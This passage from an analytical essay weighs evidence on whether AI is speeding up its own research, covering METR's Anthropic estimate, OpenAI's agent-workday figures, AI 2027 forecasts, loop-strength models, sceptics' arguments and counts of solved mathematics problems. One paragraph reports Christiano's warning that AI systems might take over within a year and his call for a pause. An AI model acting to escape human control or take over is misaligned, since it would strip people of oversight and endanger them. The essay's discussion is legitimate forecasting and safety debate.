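Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own estimate. The match is weak evidence because neither number is firm. Cotra calls hers very uncertain, and the squaring makes it sensitive to how much researchers are assumed to matter relative to computing power. For software progress to be 2.5 times as fast, researchers must work about 6 times as fast if they matter as much as computing power, but about 4 times as fast if they matter twice as much.

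A worse problem with the staff's number is that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reports that open-source developers in its early 2025 trial took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later trial, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect. METR warned that the second trial had probably missed the developers and tasks for which AI helped most. It also repeated its earlier finding that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

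Surveys have the same problem. When METR (2026) asked people about their work in the spring, the median answer was that AI had made them 3 times as fast but had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what survey question had produced an earlier claim of that size and how long people had spent answering it. The staff's figure of 12 therefore adds little support to Cotra's figure of 10. The staff may still be right about the models they use now, which are far stronger than those in the trials.

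Lines of code are easier to count. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed 8 times as many lines a day as before, though the company's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". METR (2026) analyzed that figure by assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and that researchers used to spend half their time coding. Under these assumptions, a standard economic model gives $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8, times as much research per person from coding help alone.

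Applying Cotra's steps in reverse to 2.8 gives software progress about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. That is in the lower part of METR's range for Anthropic. The true effect was smaller if much of the new code was padding, and larger if AI also helped with the rest of the job. It has probably grown since the spring.

### OpenAI's count of agent-workdays

Two months before METR's assessment, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), which counts the hours worked by agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than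 $7,000.

Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, suggests that the threefold ratio reflects longer working hours rather than research going three times as fast, since an agent can work 24 hours a day and a person works eight. A single agent running day and night for each employee would be enough to give 3 agent-workdays per human workday. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) objects that running time is not the same as discoveries or better models. An agent that works on a bug all night adds the same amount to the total whether or not it fixes the bug.

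OpenAI didn't claim a threefold speed-up, and it warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with these measures. In August, its researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly over that time, so AI may not account for the whole increase. OpenAI expects computing power to become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease, and it expects researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

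People also had to keep the agents on course. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty, but over the last six months people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

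The best sign in OpenAI's report that the agents are useful may be that researchers now post less often in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for technical help. One team has also stopped holding office hours because attendance fell. Researchers are apparently getting help from agents instead of from colleagues. This shows a change in how the work gets done, whereas METR tried to measure what the work produced. If the two companies are alike, OpenAI's figures make METR's estimate easier to believe, but they don't show how large the speed-up is.

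### From a measurement to a forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used METR's estimate to forecast dates. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues first separated AI's share of the acceleration from the rest, which gave a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling and its effect multiplies with that of the other causes, AI contributes a factor of $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.74, and the other causes contribute about 1.15. Adding the shares instead would give 1.8 for AI. The inputs matter more than the choice of method, since METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4 under the multiplicative method.

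In *AI 2027*, progress reaches the 1.7 pace about five months later, in the spring of 2027, so Lifland and colleagues say the real world is five months ahead of the scenario. The comparison covers only this quantity, and the scenario's other events are not necessarily running early too. Less than three months before, the probability of a speed-up this large by November was below 4% in the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts. They changed their forecasts because of the size of the speed-up, and a count of surprises would not have helped them.

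Their main forecast concerns the superhuman AI researcher. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. Now all of them expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They used several methods:

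| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
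| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7 speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The dates agree fairly well, but they don't come from independent evidence. Several of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, and the self-reports behind the second row have the weaknesses described above. If the measured acceleration is too high, that one error makes several of the dates too early.

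Another problem with the full model is that fewer than 4% of runs, even in its most aggressive version, matched METR's finding, so keeping only the matching runs means forecasting from the model's extremes. Those runs may match because they describe AI research correctly, or because an unusual combination of settings happened to produce the right number in November. The group looked into why its model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. When it also required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the forecasts moved later.

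Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts METR's findings but is more cautious. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting and should have changed their minds months earlier, when the companies were already describing their internal pace. He adds that past observations are noisy, and that with exponential growth, a small error in the estimated rate can greatly shift a predicted date.

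Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), has gone further. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano told Patel in an interview that AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon, and that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. His forecast combines a claim about research speed with claims about the goals and abilities of the resulting systems. METR's assessment addresses the claim about speed. Evidence about speed can't show how likely a company that built a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would be to keep control of it.

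All of these dates would be later if companies slowed down, though a partial slowdown may have less effect than it seems to. In August OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model for security reasons, and over the next week the computing power used for experiments with models of that class fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed computing power went to work on other models.

### Would AI research go the way of mathematics?

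We can't tell from present measurements whether AI will take over the parts of research that people still do. Patel offers a reason to think it will. Within about three years, AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem, and he attributes much of this progress to computers' ability to check answers in mathematics. He thinks AI research is similar enough to mathematics for the same to happen there.

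Patel considers AI research easier to automate than mathematics in one respect. Mathematicians value theorems mainly for the understanding they bring, so an AI that settles a thousand conjectures without inventing a new field has missed much of the point, a criticism Ord has made of current systems. Patel replies that AI companies have the opposite priorities. They want a recipe that makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and deep learning has advanced for a decade and a half without much new theory. Trying thousands of recipes and combining ideas from neighbouring fields would be very valuable to them.

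His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Patel reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many had already seen the advantages of attention, its central mechanism. A system that could draw on the whole literature and work without rest might have put the pieces together sooner. But the example benefits from hindsight. Researchers in 2015 had many promising pieces, and they had to train and compare models to learn which combination would work at scale.

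The analogy with mathematics is weakest when it comes to testing ideas. A computer can check a formal proof line by line with little computation, and a correct proof stays correct. To test an idea for training models, a company has to train one. It can start with a small model, but an improvement at that scale may disappear at a larger one, and a large run uses chips that other experiments need. An AI that produces a thousand ideas a day is therefore less useful in AI research than in mathematics unless it can also pick out the few worth testing. Patel could answer that Anthropic's progress doubled even though the company already had to run these tests, and Cotra's calculation counts computing power for experiments as half of what software progress needs. The need for testing may therefore slow self-improvement without stopping it.

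Plenty of AI research is easy to check. A company can time a piece of code before and after a change and confirm that the output is the same. It can see within hours whether a bug still crashes a training run, and whether a small model learns more from the same amount of data. OpenAI's staff say agents are especially good at troubleshooting their research infrastructure, which fits Patel's account. It's harder to check whether a research direction will produce useful results in a year, or whether a model with a higher benchmark score is more useful in practice. We can't infer much about these cases from the Anthropic evidence, since METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where checking is easiest.

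Easy checking isn't always enough for AI to master a task either. OpenAI reported in November that its agents succeeded on 79% of training-run checks but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Engineers can test and time inference code, so on Patel's argument it should be among the first things AI masters. The failures may not last, given how quickly AI improved at mathematics, but in November a good part of AI research that looks easy to check still needed people.

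## The view that frequent surprises come from effort, not a runaway loop

Most sceptics of a runaway loop accept that AI helps to build better AI. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates claims about the direction of AI from claims about its speed and scale, and the sceptics mainly dispute the claims about speed. They think the recent run of breakthroughs came from rapid growth in the work behind them, and that many of the surprises came from forecasters guessing too low.

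*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the leading AI companies double or triple their staff each year, and that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If each breakthrough took a fixed amount of computing on average, a typical gap of 30 days between breakthroughs would shrink to 9 days after one year and to less than 3 days after two, even if AI became no better at research. The gaps would stop shrinking when spending levelled off.

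Companies have also moved computing power towards running agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, warns against mistaking the results for self-improvement. A company that sets thousands of agents to work on measurable problems should get a fairly predictable burst of answers. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may advance faster in tasks that computers can easily check, such as mathematics, than in messier fields. If so, a cluster of famous proofs would be weak evidence about the pace of progress elsewhere.

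Effort and feedback are hard to separate completely, because better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop. It is slower than the software loop because it requires building chips and data centres.

### How strong is the loop?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist known for his early forecasts of cheap solar power, calculated in September 2026 that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to keep improving faster than nearly any other technology. But he argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI merely to avoid slowing down.

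For his chart of the loop's strength, Naam cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues. It asks whether AI's own contribution would keep progress accelerating if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, the model adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop, $S$, is the product of these three links:

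$$S = r \times u \times 6.5$$

Here $r$ is the returns ratio, and $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last number is how many points a model gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. If $S$ is above 1, progress accelerates without more people or chips, but if it is below 1, progress slows once the outside supply stops growing.

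Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. To keep up the pace, a 4.5-point gain must also roughly double research effort, so each point must increase it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, for example, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

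The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly benefit engineers. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think that is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points would be only 9% per point. The table applies their formula to other possible gains.

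| Total gain in research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop strength | Times stronger it would need to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.7% | 0.11 | 9.4 |
| 1.6 times | 3.0% | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 2 times | 4.4% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 4 times | 9.1% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 12 times | 16.8% | 1.01 | 1.0 |

In this model, Naam's range of 5 to 10 corresponds to a total gain of only 1.3 to 1.6 times, around the bottom of the range of 1.4 to 2 times for the value of people's work in METR's spring survey. The last row is the speed-up that Anthropic's staff now informally report. It would put the loop right at the threshold if the staff were using Opus 4.8, but they are using stronger models, so the gain is spread over more than 16 points.

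Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating $u$ from budgets, because a company that spends its money well will spend more on AI labour the more that labour contributes. They multiply AI's share of the research budget by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3, which reflects how much a better model is worth compared with running more copies of the old one. If AI labour takes a tenth of the budget, the loop's strength is between 0.1 and 0.2, which again matches Naam's range. If it takes half, the strength is between 0.5 and 1. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests it is changing fast.

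The loop could be strong at the end of the period even if its average strength is low. If the first 8 of the 16 points had brought no benefit and the last 8 had brought the whole fourfold gain, the recent strength would be about 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues themselves think the benefit per point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The result depends just as much on the value of $r$. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A 2026 estimate that covers the whole process of building a model puts the improvement at tenfold a year. If research inputs still only tripled, $r$ would be about 2.1, and a gain of 9% per point would be enough to pass the threshold. Research inputs have probably grown faster too, since companies now use so many agents, so the true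 $r$ may be lower than 2.1. The calculation is weak evidence because one plausible change to it reverses the answer.

Even a loop that can't sustain itself may speed up research a lot. At a strength of 0.5, each unit of progress from new chips and staff brings another half-unit through the loop, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two units. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast is therefore compatible with a loop well below the threshold, as long as outside investment keeps growing. The estimate does conflict, at least for Anthropic, with Naam's claim in September that there were no signs of acceleration.

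Naam notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next". He asks the companies for better data and says that breakthroughs could change his conclusion.

### Task horizons inside the companies

In the autumn, OpenAI and Google published some of that data, which measures how well their models handle real work inside the companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these figures with METR's task horizons, which come from tasks that a computer can score. Forecasters have extended METR's series to newer models using those models' scores on the capabilities index. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* are 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

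Naam also compares the companies' figures with the estimated frontier of 26.7 hours on 1 September. He says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts those horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare figures of the same kind.

A constant ratio would only push back the forecast dates. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every three months, real work would reach today's benchmark level in 15 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the ratio is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or the extended METR trend predicted. If that continues, the benchmark trend is a poor guide to when AI will automate research, though four months is a short period for judging a trend.

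Naam responds to three objections: that the capabilities index may be the wrong basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks can matter a lot at high success rates. If no agent could complete 15% of a company's tasks, perhaps because it lacks access to a system it needs, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to succeed on 80% overall. If success also falls with the logarithm of task length along a logistic (S-shaped) curve, and the 80% horizon is normally a fifth of the 50% horizon, then the 94% horizon is a fifth of the 80% horizon. Correcting for this would cut a ratio of 33 to about 7, which is still a large difference.

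The objection about Anthropic is harder to settle. Naam's figures come from OpenAI and Google, while the best evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, so the two sides are partly describing different companies. Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. Naam calls this irresponsible, since the company expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

Some people who believe in rapid AI self-improvement also accept that doing well on benchmarks differs from doing a job well. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel had described. Patel replies that he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, and that this limits their productivity. He still expects superintelligence by 2030.

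### Why research gets harder

The philosopher David Thorstad made a more general case in his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. According to Harris (2024) in *Summary*, Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders haven't supplied it.

One of Thorstad's reasons is that people make the easy discoveries first. Economists call this fishing-out, and the exponent $\beta$ in the standard model measures it. His example is Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of computer hardware doubles roughly every two years. The semiconductor industry kept up this pace from 1971 to 2014 only by spending far more on research, and by one leading estimate the productivity of that research fell 18-fold.

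But the same example shows that falling productivity need not stop a loop. Over those 43 years, hardware capacity doubled about 21 times. If productivity fell 18-fold while the pace stayed the same, research effort rose 18-fold, which is about 4 doublings. The returns ratio, $r$, was therefore about 5, far above the threshold of 1. AI research may have a much lower ratio. The semiconductor estimate also includes equipment in research effort, and Chan and colleagues point out that counting only labour gives a lower $r$. Still, evidence that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't rule out a loop unless they are getting harder to find faster than AI adds research effort.

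Jaime Sevilla, who studies trends in AI, made a similar objection in response to Harris. He argued that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth despite strong diminishing returns, provided that AI can do most useful work and that economic output can pay for more AI workers. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. He said they were one of five reasons for doubt, and that he was asking for an argument strong enough to overcome them.

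Duplicated effort is a separate problem, which the exponent $\lambda$ captures. Two teams that have the same idea in the same month make only one discovery. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a company that runs a hundred times as many agents gets only ten times the progress. Copies of one model could be especially prone to duplication because they tend to produce similar ideas.

Some steps also have to wait for training runs, which Chan and colleagues note can take three months or more. Adding researchers doesn't reveal the result before a run finishes. Ord considers the time each turn of the loop takes central to whether growth can ever become singular. Companies can shorten the wait by improving a model after its main training run, or by finding methods that need less training. Nobody knows how much time these workarounds can save.

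Researchers also have to wait for chips, which would slow them most if experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to inform. Chan and colleagues report that in that case, on the limited data available, better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. The obstacle is much weaker if small experiments are good enough guides to large models. Cunningham and colleagues raise a related possibility, that better algorithms are useful only with more computing power. One study they cite found that algorithms improved the efficiency of pretraining 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales, but only 1.5-fold at small ones. In an extreme case, algorithmic progress without more chips would soon stop improving models. But researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because they expected to have more chips, in which case they could look for other methods if the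 supply stopped growing.

Thorstad also argues that hardware gains produce much smaller gains in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, while performance in chess, Go and weather prediction improved by roughly the same amount each time computing power doubled. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that equate computing power with intelligence, but it is a weaker objection to the loop, because a fixed gain in test score can still raise research output by a fixed percentage. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, index points rise only with the logarithm of efficiency, yet the loop can sustain itself if each point adds about 15% to research effort.

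### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

AI researcher Nathan Lambert bases his doubts on experience training language models. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter *Interconnects*, he expects AI to become central to its own development but thinks friction will use up much of the gain. He believes people will look back and find that progress was closer to linear than exponential.

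Lambert thinks that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can try thousands of changes to reduce a model's error on a test, but reducing the error doesn't always make the model more useful. Agents do best with a single measure to improve, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He says that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He remembers similar excitement about automated machine learning during his doctorate, and says it never changed how he worked.

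He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel. A researcher with three or four agents gets much more done. Some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If AI does 80% of a job instantly, the remaining 20% limits the speed-up to 5 times. For researchers to work 10 times as fast, as Cotra estimates for Anthropic, AI would have to take over at least 90% of their work.

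The last source of friction is how companies allocate computing power. Research leaders decide who gets it, and Lambert doubts that they would let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth without supervision. He considers this a small but permanent obstacle.

Lambert's earlier forecast has had mixed results. In April 2025, he responded to *AI 2027* with Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, which predicted a great deal of progress without an obvious acceleration. METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence against this prediction. But Lambert also warned in the essay that companies treat public benchmarks as training goals and pay for new training data that looks almost identical to the tests. METR's main measurement may have the same problem because it comes from benchmark scores.

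A reader of the 2025 essay replied that *AI 2027* already allowed for messy research. In the scenario, automating all the coding speeds up AI research only about fivefold, and the larger gains come after AI surpasses people at the whole job of research. Lambert and *AI 2027* therefore agree that automating coding isn't enough, but differ on how soon AI will learn the rest of the job.

Anthropic's data can support either side. The share of its research that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Commenting on the data, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns that delegating tasks does not necessarily speed up progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users remains unclear. Narayanan expects people to keep the work that falls between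 tasks, which is hard to delegate because it is hard to specify. He also thinks this remaining role keeps people in control.

Practitioners disagree about how long such limits will last. Lambert cites a September interview in which John Schulman expected AI researchers to become ten times as productive within about two years, while Charlie O'Neill expected it to take five to ten years because absorbing information and choosing the next experiment are difficult. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already roughly reached the tenfold gain. Either Anthropic is far ahead or people mean different things by "ten times".

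Lambert says he would take a runaway loop more seriously if AI made foundational, imaginative breakthroughs in AI research. He is very uncertain whether the companies have already seen such breakthroughs and not made them public.

### Do breakthroughs use up ideas?

In most growth models, research gets harder because of the ideas themselves, regardless of which ones people choose to study. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that researchers can also make their field's next breakthrough harder by crowding around the last one. They analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025.

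The researchers measure exhaustion using the nouns in the papers' abstracts. They treat each distinct noun as an idea, and call it stable if at least ten papers use it in each of two successive years. An idea counts as alive from when it first becomes stable until it has gone three years without being stable, though it can return later. They fit a curve to the number of living ideas over time. The curve rises towards a ceiling, as an animal population does when food is limited, and they then allow for a decline.

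The study covers three breakthroughs: the image-recognition system AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017, and the large language models that became prominent from 2022. Each raised the ceiling on the number of living ideas, but the number later fell below it. The fall was modest after AlexNet and severe after the transformer. Since 2022 the number has started to bend downwards while the field is still expanding. Researchers' attention has also narrowed. Of roughly 919,000 moves by authors from one area of computer science to another, 54% ended in AI. The same cycle appeared in structural biology after two major advances.

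Lu and colleagues say that the period since 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion. Their definition makes this harder, because a word that first appears in 2025 can't count as stable until the 2026 papers are available. Counting nouns is also a rough way to count ideas, because a field that settles on standard terms will use fewer distinct words even if its researchers are still making discoveries.

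The study provides no evidence that gaps between breakthroughs are shrinking. By its dates, both gaps are five years long, and two gaps are too few to show a trend. When Lu and colleagues write that "the cycle is compressing", they mean that ideas run out sooner after each breakthrough. They suspect that this makes the next breakthrough harder to reach, but they don't measure how long it takes. Their data also end before the results of 2026. AI agents could relieve the shortage of ideas if they explore more widely than people, but Narayanan worries that widespread use of similar models will make ideas more alike.

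### Why estimates of the returns ratio differ

Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about the returns ratio, $r$, than Cunningham and colleagues, who set it at 1. They start from estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. Averaging these gives a $\lambda$ of 1.40 and a $\beta$ of 1.01, so $r$ is 1.386. Each doubling of software quality would then take 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and by then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

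The estimates behind the average are very uncertain. The 90% interval runs from 0.727 to 2.094 for the first area, from 0.380 to 2.708 for the second and from 1.069 to 3.212 for the third, so only the third lies entirely above 1. If $\beta$ stays at 1.01, nine doublings take about 8 months at the top of the first interval and about 8 years at the bottom, where each doubling takes longer than the last. The data for a single area of research are therefore consistent with both an intelligence explosion and a gradual slowdown.

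The value of $\lambda$ is suspicious too. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers produces 2.6 times as much progress, when duplicated effort should keep the increase below double. The estimate is probably too high because computing power grew alongside the number of researchers, so some of the gains attributed to researchers came from computing power. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make $r$ too high. Lowering $\lambda$ to 1 while keeping $\beta$ at 1.01 would put $r$ just below the threshold, but re-estimating $\lambda$ would also change the estimate of $\beta$.

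Other errors could make $r$ too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining. They also equate a more capable model with a larger number of researchers, though one brilliant researcher may achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting people who publish papers, which could bias the result in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues use the growth of staff and computing power instead, so some of the difference between 1.386 and 1 comes from measuring different inputs.

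The larger disagreement about the loop's strength arises because the researchers ask different questions. Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if AI did all the research, and assume that research effort would then grow in proportion to software quality. In the formula used by Cunningham and colleagues, this makes the last two links multiply to 1, so the loop's strength equals $r$. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.56 describes a period when people still did much of the work. Both could be right, because putting 1.386 into their formula raises the strength to only 0.78, too weak to sustain itself, but the same loop would run away under full automation. Naam doubts that even fully autonomous self-improvement would lead to a runaway explosion.

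An experiment inside an AI company could narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then comparing their progress. If extra researchers achieve little without extra chips, computing power is a serious bottleneck. Because this would be expensive, they propose using AI agents as the extra labour, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Managers' guesses would have the same weakness as other self-reports.

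A second experiment could measure $u$ by randomly assigning teams an older or a newer model with the same computing budget. If the models were one index point apart, the threshold would be a gain of only 15%, which would be hard to detect. METR's later trial could not distinguish an 18% saving in time from no effect. With models five points apart, the newer one would have to roughly double a team's research output to reach the threshold, which would be much easier to detect.

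## Whether the gaps have shrunk

Most people in this dispute agree that AI breakthroughs have been coming faster, but they disagree about why. How much faster depends on what one counts. A list compiled in hindsight can show shrinking gaps even if breakthroughs didn't speed up, and Kurzweil's milestones may be an example. Measurements that follow a fixed rule are better evidence. One can count how many problems on mathematicians' lists of unsolved problems are solved each year, or time how long a measured AI ability takes to double or how long it takes a model to master a new test. These methods track breakthroughs and capabilities, but they don't measure whether anyone was surprised.

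### Famous problems in mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the best count so far. It ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and tracks when the top 100 were solved. Thirty-two were solved in six months, from about June to November 2026. The previous record for a whole year was four, and fewer than 32 were solved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. The average gap between solutions was therefore at least 13 months from 1992 to 2025, three months in the best earlier year, and less than six days in those six months of 2026.

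An older baseline makes the earlier figure believable. For AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, researchers collected the conjectures they found on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when people had proposed and resolved them, and updated the list in 2020. The waiting times fitted a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of any group of open conjectures would still be open a century later. At that rate, a list of 100 problems would lose about 21 in 34 years, which is compatible with djbinder's total. If 32 out of 100 fall in half a year, the half-life $h$ is

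$$h = \frac{0.5 \times \ln 2}{\ln(1/0.68)} \approx 0.9 \text{ years}$$

or about 11 months. It describes one burst, and the 68 problems that remain may well be harder than the 32 that fell.

Ranking problems by mentions can make earlier solutions look rarer than they were. A problem solved in 1995 has had three decades to drop out of the literature or change its name. For example, after Gerd Faltings proved the Mordell conjecture in 1983, mathematicians began to call it Faltings's theorem. Problems solved this autumn have also just had a burst of attention. But the bias would have to be enormous to change the conclusion. Even if the count had missed nine out of every ten solutions between 1992 and 2025, the true number would be at most about 310, or one every 40 days, which is still seven times the recent gap.

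Frequently mentioned problems aren't always the important ones either. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by having several language models compare them in pairs for significance, reach across fields, fame and practical impact. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that a single OpenAI release in October covered 90 of those 500. So a large share of the best-known problems were solved within months on either ranking, though the exact share depends on the list.

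Anyone counting breakthroughs must also decide when a problem is solved. In its edition of 6 October, ProofAtlas marked 238 of the 500 problems as simply open and another 243 as open with special cases solved. Nearly half the list could therefore add to the count or not, depending on whether solving special cases qualifies as a breakthrough. Epoch AI avoids this judgement in its collection of open problems by including only those for which a computer program can check a proposed solution. This makes its list narrower, because a program can check whether a particular curve or matrix has the required properties, but most famous conjectures are about infinitely many cases at once.

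Problems also overlap, so the number of breakthroughs depends on how one counts them. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the points in a certain vertical strip where the zeta function equals zero lie on the strip's centre line. On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof that none of these points lies in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. The mathematician Frank Calegari called this "a very strong intermediate result". The full hypothesis was proved 45 days later, and it implies that part of the October result. Someone listing breakthroughs could therefore record two, 45 days apart, or only one if they kept just the strongest version of each result.

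The evidence doesn't support the idea that AI shortened the gaps by targeting problems that a single counterexample can settle. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, according to djbinder. Leech and colleagues put the proportion in the October release at 21%.

The choice of problems matters more than these details. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, many of them obscure. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them moved from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. That is one every five and a half days, about the same as the gap for the 100 most-discussed problems in late 2026. Gaps of under a week are therefore not new in mathematics, but in 2026 famous problems began to be solved as often as obscure ones had been before.

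The Erdős list also shows that the date of a record's update can mislead. Mathematicians had solved some of the 111 problems years earlier, and their status changed when someone rediscovered or verified the solution. A chart of status changes would make decades of scattered work look like a burst of breakthroughs in 2024 and 2025.

The gaps between solutions to famous problems clearly shrank, and nearly all of the change came in 2026. No earlier year had more than four solutions, so the average gap in a calendar year had never fallen below three months. The record looks more like a sudden jump than the end of a gradual narrowing.

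### One release in different units

Including OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 in a series of gaps requires choosing a unit first. *Cited by AGI*, DePue's index of authors cited in the release, counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, all released on the same day.

Manuscripts outnumber families by almost two to one, and many results depend on others. One proof in the release answers a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, namely whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results in the release, so someone counting manuscripts would record three breakthroughs even if a reader interested only in Hilbert's problem would see one.

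The table spreads the October results evenly over the 66 days since OpenAI's previous release of several mathematical results, around 1 August. It leaves out the Navier–Stokes solution, which OpenAI published separately on 8 September. The numbers of solved problems and computer-checked proofs are based on percentages from Leech and colleagues.

| Unit | Number on 6 October | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
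| Releases | 1 | 66 days |
| Results worthy of a Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics | at least 3 | 22 days or less |
| Problems in the ProofAtlas top 500 | 90 | 18 hours |
| Results with a complete computer-checked proof | about 156 | 10 hours |
| Problems solved in full | about 234 | 7 hours |
| Families of results | 372 | 4 hours |
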